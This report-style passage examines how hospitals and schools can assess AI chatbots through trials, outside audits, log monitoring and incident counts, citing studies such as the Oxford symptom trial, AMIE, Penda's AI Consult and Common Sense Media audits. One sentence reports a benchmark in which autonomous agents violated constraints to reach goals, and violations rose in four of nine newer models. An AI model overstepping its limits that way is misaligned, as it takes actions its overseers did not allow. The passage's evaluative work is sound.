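People often argue that the lag matters little because newer models are better. They treat an old result as a lower bound and expect a chatbot that summarised letters well in 2024 to do at least as well now. A hospital could have used similar reasoning in February 2025 to justify installing DeepSeek based on research on earlier models.

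An older model's score can sometimes show that a newer model meets an institution's standard. Suppose a hospital requires 95% accuracy in listing the medicines in discharge letters, and an older model scored 96% on letters like the hospital's. If the newer model is at least as good at this task, with the same instructions and software around it, it also meets the standard. This reasoning works only if the older model met the standard. If it scored 75%, the hospital learns only that the newer model scores at least 75%, which doesn't show whether it reaches 95%.

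The argument is stronger against papers that report failure. ChatGPT's failure at a task in 2023 is poor evidence that current models would fail at it. Readers can easily miss this because many abstracts, 52.5% by Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate, state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. They add that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", because nobody knows whether a given result would change until someone repeats the test.

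It is less clear whether newer models are also safer. In mental health tests of nine chatbots, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that newer versions generally showed less concerning behaviour than older ones from the same family, with Grok as the exception. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations through three OpenAI models. Between GPT-4o and the later GPT-5-mini, the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, but the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. The overall score hardly changed, so a school or clinic that checked only the total would have missed the decline. However, a language model did the scoring, and the difference may partly reflect GPT-5-mini's small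 size rather than its generation.

Real conversations also give some reason to doubt that newer models are safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) includes 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1. The safety assessment flagged 19.0% of their conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1. The newer model handled later conversations, when people may have been asking harder questions, so the rise does not prove that it was less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by giving old and new models the same 40 scenarios. Violations fell in five of the nine successors and rose in four. The scenarios concern agents that act by themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about a chatbot that drafts letters. Still, it is not safe to assume that a newer model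 will do better on a particular safety property.

An institution can rerun the old test on the new version instead of assuming that the results still hold. This takes little work if the researchers kept their test cases, but the scoring must also stay the same. *CARE-MH* (2026), which reran mental health benchmarks, found that testing newer models produced large deviations on several measures. It also warns that results depend on the model that does the scoring, which developers replace too.

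An old study is not relevant to something it never measured, even if the model has since improved in every respect. A high exam score from 2024 may well be a lower bound on today's exam score, but it isn't a bound on how many errors reach a patient's record, because that also depends on the people who check the output. Suppose an older AI scribe makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 notes, and doctors catch 9 of them. A better scribe makes only 4 errors, but the doctors have come to trust it and catch only 2, so twice as many errors get through as before.

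## Trials with patients, clinicians and pupils

Trials with real users can detect problems that tests of the model alone miss, such as doctors trusting an AI scribe too much. Medicine has few such trials (Chen and colleagues counted 19 randomised ones with real patient data), and rigorous classroom trials are scarce too.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

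The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

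| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

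The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The table shows where the models' knowledge was lost. Some of it never came out in the conversation, often because the participant left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only partial information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. More was lost when participants saw a relevant condition on the screen but didn't report it in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants'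 final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes two participants who had the same scenario. Both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other left this out, and GPT-4o suggested a painkiller and rest in a dark room.

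Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. When the researchers gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A supplier that tests its product only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how well it works and look for weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

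The participants weren't ill, which limits what the trial can show about real patients. Someone with a real headache can describe it first-hand but may also be frightened, so real patients might do better or worse. The trial measured safety only indirectly, through the choice of action, and nobody could come to harm.

### Were the models too old?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. They released a first version of the paper in April 2025 and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* on 9 February 2026, nearly 18 months after the trial began. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports the technology columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the participants had used only those three models. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models answer health questions much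 better than the one in the trial and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

This is a good objection to judging a current product by the trial's percentages. It applies less to the gap between the model and its users, because only part of that gap depends on the model's medical knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a more knowledgeable model could raise that figure by about five points at most.

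The models alone averaged 56.3% in choosing a course of action, which left more room for improvement. However, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The most accurate, o1-mini, reached 78%. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by four points. This suggests that these models tended to recommend too much care, whereas the people in the Oxford trial tended to choose too little.

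What a person tells a chatbot depends on both the person and the chatbot. A model that asks good questions can recover a missing symptom, so OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions is relevant, although it counts questions asked, not correct decisions. Whether people act on the advice is mostly up to them, but a chatbot can make this easier by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. The trial offers some evidence that a better model does not automatically help users. GPT-4o alone chose the best course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

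*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more broadly that tests skip the stage where a patient's history has to be drawn out, which is where users struggle. Two larger studies by Google researchers have since examined this stage.

*SymptomAI* (2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot, to test whether the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate when it was instructed to ask follow-up questions than when the user led the conversation. Every group had a chatbot, and clinicians judged the chatbot's list, not what users decided to do. The trial can therefore show whether the instructions draw out more of the model's knowledge, but not whether people use that knowledge or would do better with a search engine.

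*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two chatbots that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, while safety ratings were similarly high in all three groups. People using the guided versions also felt better prepared. A supplier's design choices clearly affect the conversation, but people answered the survey immediately afterwards, and their feeling of being prepared does not show that they would make good decisions.

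### Testing a diagnostic chatbot at a Boston clinic

An institution can also run a trial while it is using the system, with safeguards for the people involved. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston used AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary.

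A physician watched every conversation live by screen-sharing. The physician had to stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, if the patient became seriously distressed by it or asked to stop, or if the AI's advice might be clinically harmful. No conversation had to be stopped. The physician spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date that AMIE had wrong. After every conversation, the physician discussed it with the patient and corrected any errors. The result therefore supports the safety of AMIE when a physician is watching and a doctor's appointment follows, but it is much weaker evidence that AMIE is safe by itself.

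The study also excluded many of the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous, including patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Patients had to have English listed as their main language and own a computer, not just a phone. Even with this screening, two of the 114 people who started a chat had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that didn't match the reason recorded for their appointment. A hospital that limits a chatbot to low-risk patients should expect some higher-risk patients to use it.

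AMIE's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent doctors rated its treatment plans, which patients never saw, as similar in safety to those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment, a problem that no test of the model would have revealed.

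The system had become slow after 50 conversations, so the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting minimal loss of quality. This created a version gap in the middle of the trial, and each model's safety record covers 50 patients instead of 100. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

### Two studies of the same tool in Nairobi

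Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, studied its AI Consult tool, which checks what a clinician types into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without it between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Their summary reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579.

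Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so their definition of an error must have been broad. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

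Penda had tested the tool extensively before the rollout, but its staff learned only by watching clinicians at work that many were getting the advice too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. They also found that clinicians often ignored red warnings that were mostly sound. The tool's effect grew after Penda fixed the speed and added coaching, feedback, and recognition for clinicians who used it well. The results therefore apply to the tool with this support, and a clinic that only installed the software might get less from it.

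Safety checks ran alongside use from the start. Penda introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024 and audited 100 randomly chosen cases during its early use. It found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. Partly because of that audit, Penda's leaders decided to try the redesigned version more widely in 2025. During the 2025 study, staff reviewed reports of patient harm and found none directly caused by the tool's advice. The study left out telemedicine, dental care and some routine appointments.

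Fewer errors in the records might not mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 of their patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025, and followed each patient for 14 days. They excluded people who needed emergency care, came for planned visits such as vaccinations, couldn't consent, or couldn't be contacted later.

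Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Clinicians with the tool wrote better records and treatment plans.

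An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red warning. It judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The panel disagreed with most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice, so the clinicians were not a reliable check on bad advice. However, independent reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool.

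### Mathematics lessons with and without a tutor's rules

Some experimental evidence supports the Department for Education's expectation that a tutoring product should start with hints. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some classes practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, others with a tutor version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group with only their usual books and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

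The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than the control group, who had no chatbot. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the control group. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions successful.

GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would not necessarily solve this problem. If pupils learn less because they copy answers, a more accurate chatbot gives them more correct answers to copy. The difference here came from the instructions, which the supplier controls. The experiment can't show whether the loss would last, since the exam came soon after the practice.

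*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with much closer supervision. It ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly chose whether the tutor was a person working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

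Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor and 56.2% for those given a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The advantage over hints is much more certain. None of these figures measures what pupils remembered weeks later.

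The human tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged. They most often edited messages for pace, because LearnLM kept producing probing questions after pupils had become frustrated or already understood. Without supervision, pupils would have received those questions and might have given up.

The trial included safety as an explicit outcome. Afterwards, the tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The paper reports the errors as 0.1% of all 3,617 messages, but the review it describes covered only the 926 that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor overlooked and approved. The true error rate may still be very low, but it could be higher than 0.1%.

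### What an institution can learn from a trial

| Study | Data collection | Main groups left out | How it measured safety | Start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 8 weeks | Children, people who don't speak English, real patients | Choice of action in invented cases | 18 months (8 to first version) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | About 7 months | Emergencies, pregnancy, mental health | Conversations a physician had to stop | At least 8 months |
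| Korom and colleagues | 11 weeks | Telemedicine, dental and some routine care | Errors and reports of harm | About 6 months |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 12 weeks | Emergencies, planned wellness visits | Serious events and expert review | 14 months |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions | Pupils outside one high school | Unaided exam scores, not harmful content | About 20 months |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Up to 2 months | Pupils outside the 13–15 age group | Review of messages | About 7 months |

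A trial can show whether a tool changes what people do, and roughly how much, if the outcome is fairly common. It can also reveal problems such as slow warnings or unread transcripts in time for the institution to fix them. An institution that relies on someone else's trial has to check that its users and version match those in the trial, and keep the same safeguards. By the time the LearnLM results appeared, Google had built the model's teaching abilities into Gemini, and the paper advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

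Rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose that each patient has the same small probability *p* of harm, independently of the others. The probability that none of 100 patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 2.95%. If *p* were higher, a study of this size would record at least one case more than 95% of the time. For larger samples, this threshold for *p* is close to 3 divided by the number of patients, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

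AMIE's record of no stopped conversations in 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For each model, which 50 patients used, the limit is about 6%. The clinic has roughly 40,000 patients, and if each used AMIE once, a 3% rate would mean 1,200 conversations that a physician ought to stop. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show this. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 patients to use the system without a stopped conversation, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of patients included.

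Penda's audits show how easily a small sample can miss unsafe advice. The early audit found none in 99 cases, while the later review rated 11 of 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe and inappropriate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the later review covered only red warnings from a redesigned tool. But if 1.1% of the early advice had been unsafe, an audit of 99 cases would still have found none of it about one time in three.

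The upper limit on risk also depends on whether a study counts messages or pupils. The 3,617 tutoring messages contained no harmful content, and if they were independent, the rule of three would put the limit below 0.1% of messages. But they went to at most 165 pupils, and messages to the same pupil are not independent. If the risk depends mainly on the pupil (one who mentions self-harm, for instance), the limit is about 1.8% of pupils at best.

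Harms that also happen without AI, such as deaths and hospital admissions, need even larger samples, because a trial has to compare two rates instead of looking for a single case. In the randomised Nairobi trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. After adjustment, this result is compatible with anything from the tool cutting the odds of such events by 70% to nearly doubling them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

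## Audits and monitoring of products already in use

Few institutions could enrol 100,000 patients in a trial of one tool. Examining products that people already use costs less, and can be done from outside with test accounts or from inside by reading real conversations. Because these checks happen after use has begun, they can help to end an assurance lag but can't prevent one.

### How an outside audit works

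Since 2024, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, has tested AI products used by children. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out the procedure. The auditors ask the company behind a product for information and go ahead whether or not it replies. They list the product's features and write a test plan. Testers then play curious, vulnerable and provocative teenagers, where possible on accounts registered to children with the protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt, because the same question can get different answers. Specialists in child development, mental health and education help judge the replies.

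The rating has five levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A product with a documented severe harm is rated "high" even if testers think the harm is unlikely, and "unacceptable" if they think it is more likely but still infrequent. Good performance elsewhere doesn't offset the harm. A "high" rating therefore means that testers found either a serious harm or a milder one that happens often, but readers can't tell from the rating how often a pupil would encounter it.

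The auditors take money from philanthropists and from the industry, including makers of some products they test, and say that they alone control the findings. This funding might make them lenient, and their campaigning for child safety might make them harsh. Their ratings do at least vary by product. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rated Sonar "minimal", Alongside "low" and Wysa "unacceptable". The two that did well are school-based, according to Seattle's Child's *Report finds serious safety gaps in AI mental health apps for tweens/teens*.

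### Google's AI in schools

Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (January 2026) rates the school-account version of Google's chatbot as high risk. An administrator can label a group of pupils "under 18", which turns on content filters, but Gemini makes no further distinction by age. A kindergartner and a high-school junior with that label get the same response to the same prompt. The replies averaged an 11th-grade reading level, which suits pupils of about 16. The finding about age doesn't depend much on the number of prompts tested, because it concerns how Google designed the product.

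The mental health findings depend on how the prompts were worded. Across 13 topics, Gemini often recognised a problem when the tester stated it plainly in a short chat, but missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD when the tester was less direct. It described impulsive behaviour as "trusting your gut". In one conversation it named possible symptoms of psychosis, then dropped the subject when the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. In another it responded well to a statement about self-harm, then listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange. These failures are serious, but the report gives no pass rates, so a school can't tell how often they happened.

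The auditors also credited Gemini with protecting pupils' data well, refusing romantic role play and ending some conversations it classified as unsafe. Its Guided Learning mode teaches by asking questions, as the Department for Education wants, but the mode would still write a whole essay on request, and pupils could switch it off. Administrators could not block conversations about mental health without turning Gemini off altogether.

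Audits go out of date as quickly as other evaluations. In August 2026, Google opened Gemini in its Classroom software to pupils of all ages. Torney, who leads the audits at Common Sense Media, then repeated the January findings in the present tense in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. The article mentions no new test, although a chatbot can improve or get worse in seven months.

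Two assessments in September 2025 rated the under-13 and teenage versions of Google's Gemini as high risk. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Google told TechCrunch that it had policies and adversarial testing for under-18s, that it had added safeguards after seeing the problematic replies, and that some of the items assessed weren't available to under-18 accounts. Google raised a more substantial objection in July 2026, after an audit that did publish rates.

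Common Sense Media's *Google Search* covers AI Overview (the summary above search results) and AI Mode (a chatbot built into the search page). Pupils can reach both on school-issued laptops, and schools cannot switch either off. Between 19 May and 1 July, testers ran 2,624 interactions on accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. For each feature, they identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a helpline or a medical referral.

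| Prompts about | AI Overview gave a helpline or referral | AI Mode did |
|---|---|---|
| All topics that called for one | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

The auditors set a minimum of 95% for clear crisis disclosures, and only AI Mode's figure for suicidal thoughts reaches it. The gap between the two features suggests that Google could do better with technology it already has. Referrals could also fail, because both features sometimes gave the number of an eating-disorder helpline that closed in 2023.

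Google told PBS that the audit used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that the company could not reproduce many of the replies (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). The first objection is partly right. The testers chose the prompts, so 58% is not the share of real children in distress whom AI Overview would help. But few searches involve a crisis, so testers have to write prompts that do. A teenager could realistically type the prompt "I can't stop using even when I want to".

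The difficulty of reproducing replies is a weaker defence, since the auditors also found that the same question got different answers. This variation does make a single shocking screenshot poor evidence, and rates across hundreds of prompts are much better. Google also said it had made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the auditors had not checked those changes before publication.

### Chatbots that doctors already use

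Experts can also compare products by marking their answers to the same questions. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are chatbots marketed for clinical decisions, and 40% of American physicians reportedly use OpenEvidence. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared both chatbots with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It began with 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and a panel of three AI models marked the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have learned the benchmark answers in training, which could also bias them as markers.

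The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians marked the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and three of them assessed each answer. The general models matched or beat the specialist tools, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*.

Both suppliers dispute the result. According to The Medical Republic, OpenEvidence complained that the general models may have seen the benchmark questions in training and that one benchmark, HealthBench, scores style above clinical substance. The first complaint is much weaker for the 100 real queries. Another criticism of the study, low agreement among the AI markers, would likewise weaken the benchmark scores but not the physicians' judgements. The chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, argued that complete-sounding answers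 are not the same as good ones, and that declining a vague or risky question may be safer. This objection applies to human markers too. Marking the answers can't show whether a doctor who gets no answer looks the matter up properly or opens ChatGPT instead.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions and 620 queries that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy and four other qualities. On the real queries, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points.

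The queries came from OpenEvidence's own users, so the product has had the most chance to get questions like these right. That can't fully explain the preference, because it also held on the HealthBench questions. The two studies share only one general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they marked HealthBench answers differently. One used a panel of AI models, and the other had physicians choose between two answers. A hospital deciding between these products would do better to have its own doctors mark answers to its own questions than to rely on one of the studies.

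### Distress that emerges gradually

Most tests of how a chatbot responds to distress use one clear message, but people often disclose distress in pieces. A pupil revising with a chatbot might mention bad sleep, then a skipped meal, then a missed class, none of which is a crisis by itself.

Common Sense Media (2025) found that four major chatbots handled brief exchanges about teenagers' mental health well but did much worse in longer ones. The audit could not separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of how the user disclosed the problem. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment that could separate these two effects.

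Three community mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at one of three levels of concern. Every scenario used the same 21 everyday messages, such as a request for help with a reply to a friend. Five cues appeared either together in the last message or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The conversation was equally long in both conditions, so length alone can't explain a difference between them.

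Two of the support workers set a standard for the final reply in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard in the other three. An AI judge then classified the final replies from more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
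|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the cues were spread out, but four of the models responded much more weakly. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support 71% of the time, but with the firmness the support workers wanted only 3% of the time. Those workers all belong to one service in London, and others might set a different standard. GPT-5.5's drop from 100% to 71% doesn't depend on their standard, because it measures only whether the model suggested support.

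The scoring covered only the final reply, so a model that suggested help at message 11 and did not repeat it got no credit. The user's messages were scripted, so if the model asked how the person was sleeping, the next message ignored the question and asked about dinner. This removed the chatbot's best means of finding out more. The researchers also tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and safety filters that a supplier adds, so a finished product may do better. A supplier can check this by running the same two versions of each conversation through its own product, and a school could ask to see the results.

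### Reading real conversations

A scripted test covers only the situations its writer thought of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in finding a low failure rate.

Ash's conversational model can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. To look for cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran an AI judge four times on each conversation and sent psychologists the conversations that only the judge had flagged.

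| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The AI judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| The classifier had already caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Neither layer gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The judge flagged fewer conversations in December partly because the researchers had raised the threshold. In September, a conversation needed only one flag across four runs, and that lower threshold produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

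Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But most of the conversations that the psychologists read turned out to involve no risk, so they could not have been failures to help. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is 3.75%. That is too high for Ash as a whole, because it leaves out the 456 conversations the classifier caught. If all of those were genuine cases, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.56%.

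Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, Ash could have failed in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean missing half of them. Calculated from the six cases alone, the upper limit on the failure rate in conversations involving risk is about 39%. The larger audit makes a figure that high seem unlikely, but it relied on the AI judge to find the cases.

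The conversations contained details that a test writer would probably not have invented. One user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the danger was. The classifier missed the later coded messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but offered no crisis resources, though the user had received some a week earlier and got them again three days later. A test of a single conversation would have missed that history. The researchers also ran four published benchmarks. On two of them, Ash and the general models all scored close to 100%, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from those results.

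### A hospital that built its own checks

Stanford Medicine in California monitors ChatEHR, a system it built to let staff question a patient's record in ordinary language. ChatEHR uses models from several developers. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how it grew from 15 testers in January 2025 to more than 150 that summer. On 9 September the hospital opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians, who had to watch a training video first. Within three months, 1,075 trained users had held 23,000 sessions. This is another evaluation written by the people who built the system.

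Stanford checks fixed tasks differently from open conversation. For a fixed task, such as screening patients for transfer to another hospital, clinicians prepare a test set of records with the correct answers. The team reruns the test whenever a developer updates or withdraws the model, which addresses the gap between the version tested and the version in use. It also adds clinicians' corrections from daily use to the test set.

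No such set can cover a chat window where a doctor may ask anything. Stanford therefore sorts the logged questions by task and measures errors in the most common tasks. The most common task was summarizing. The team broke summaries from a tenth of the sessions into claims and compared each claim with the patient's record. Shah and colleagues estimate that a summary contained on average 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

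That average counts a wrong date the same as a wrong dose, and it doesn't show how many errors the doctors noticed. Users can mark an answer as bad, but only if they spot the mistake. Still, few hospitals that use a summarising tool could estimate how many errors it makes. Stanford could because its data scientists work inside the IT department and have access to the logs. A primary school, or a small hospital that buys its chatbot as part of a larger package, usually has neither the staff nor the access.

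### Who may read the logs

Auditors tend to have either independence from the company or access to its user data, but not both. Common Sense Media can publish what it likes about Google but cannot see what children type. Google could check real searches to see whether the audit's prompts were contrived. Slingshot's researchers could read real conversations, but only from users who had agreed to share them for research, who may be more trusting or less distressed than other users. The transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't recheck the psychologists' decisions.

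Secrecy has a good purpose, since few people would confide in a chatbot if strangers could later read the conversation. Schools face the same conflict between secrecy and monitoring. Google keeps pupils' Gemini conversations, and a school's administrators can read them, but teachers can't unless they have administrator rights. Common Sense Media also found that staff had little ability to get alerts about worrying conversations. A counsellor might therefore learn of a pupil's distress only if an administrator happened to look. Wider access would help the counsellor, but it might also lead pupils to confide in a chatbot on their own phones instead.

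An outside clinician could read a random sample of transcripts under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the rates. A hospital that has secured the monitoring rights NHS England recommends could arrange this, but a school that accepts a supplier's standard terms may not be able to.

### Why incident counts give no rate

When nobody shares logs, the public learns about failures mostly from the press. Databases collect these stories, and their totals are rising. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a total says little about danger. It combines how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. Roughly,

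reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose newspapers carry 5 stories about harmful replies from school chatbots in one year and 20 the next. If pupils used the chatbots twice as much and journalists were twice as likely to cover a case, those two changes would explain the whole increase, even if the chatbots were no more dangerous. Nobody can distinguish this from a real deterioration without knowing how much the chatbots were used.

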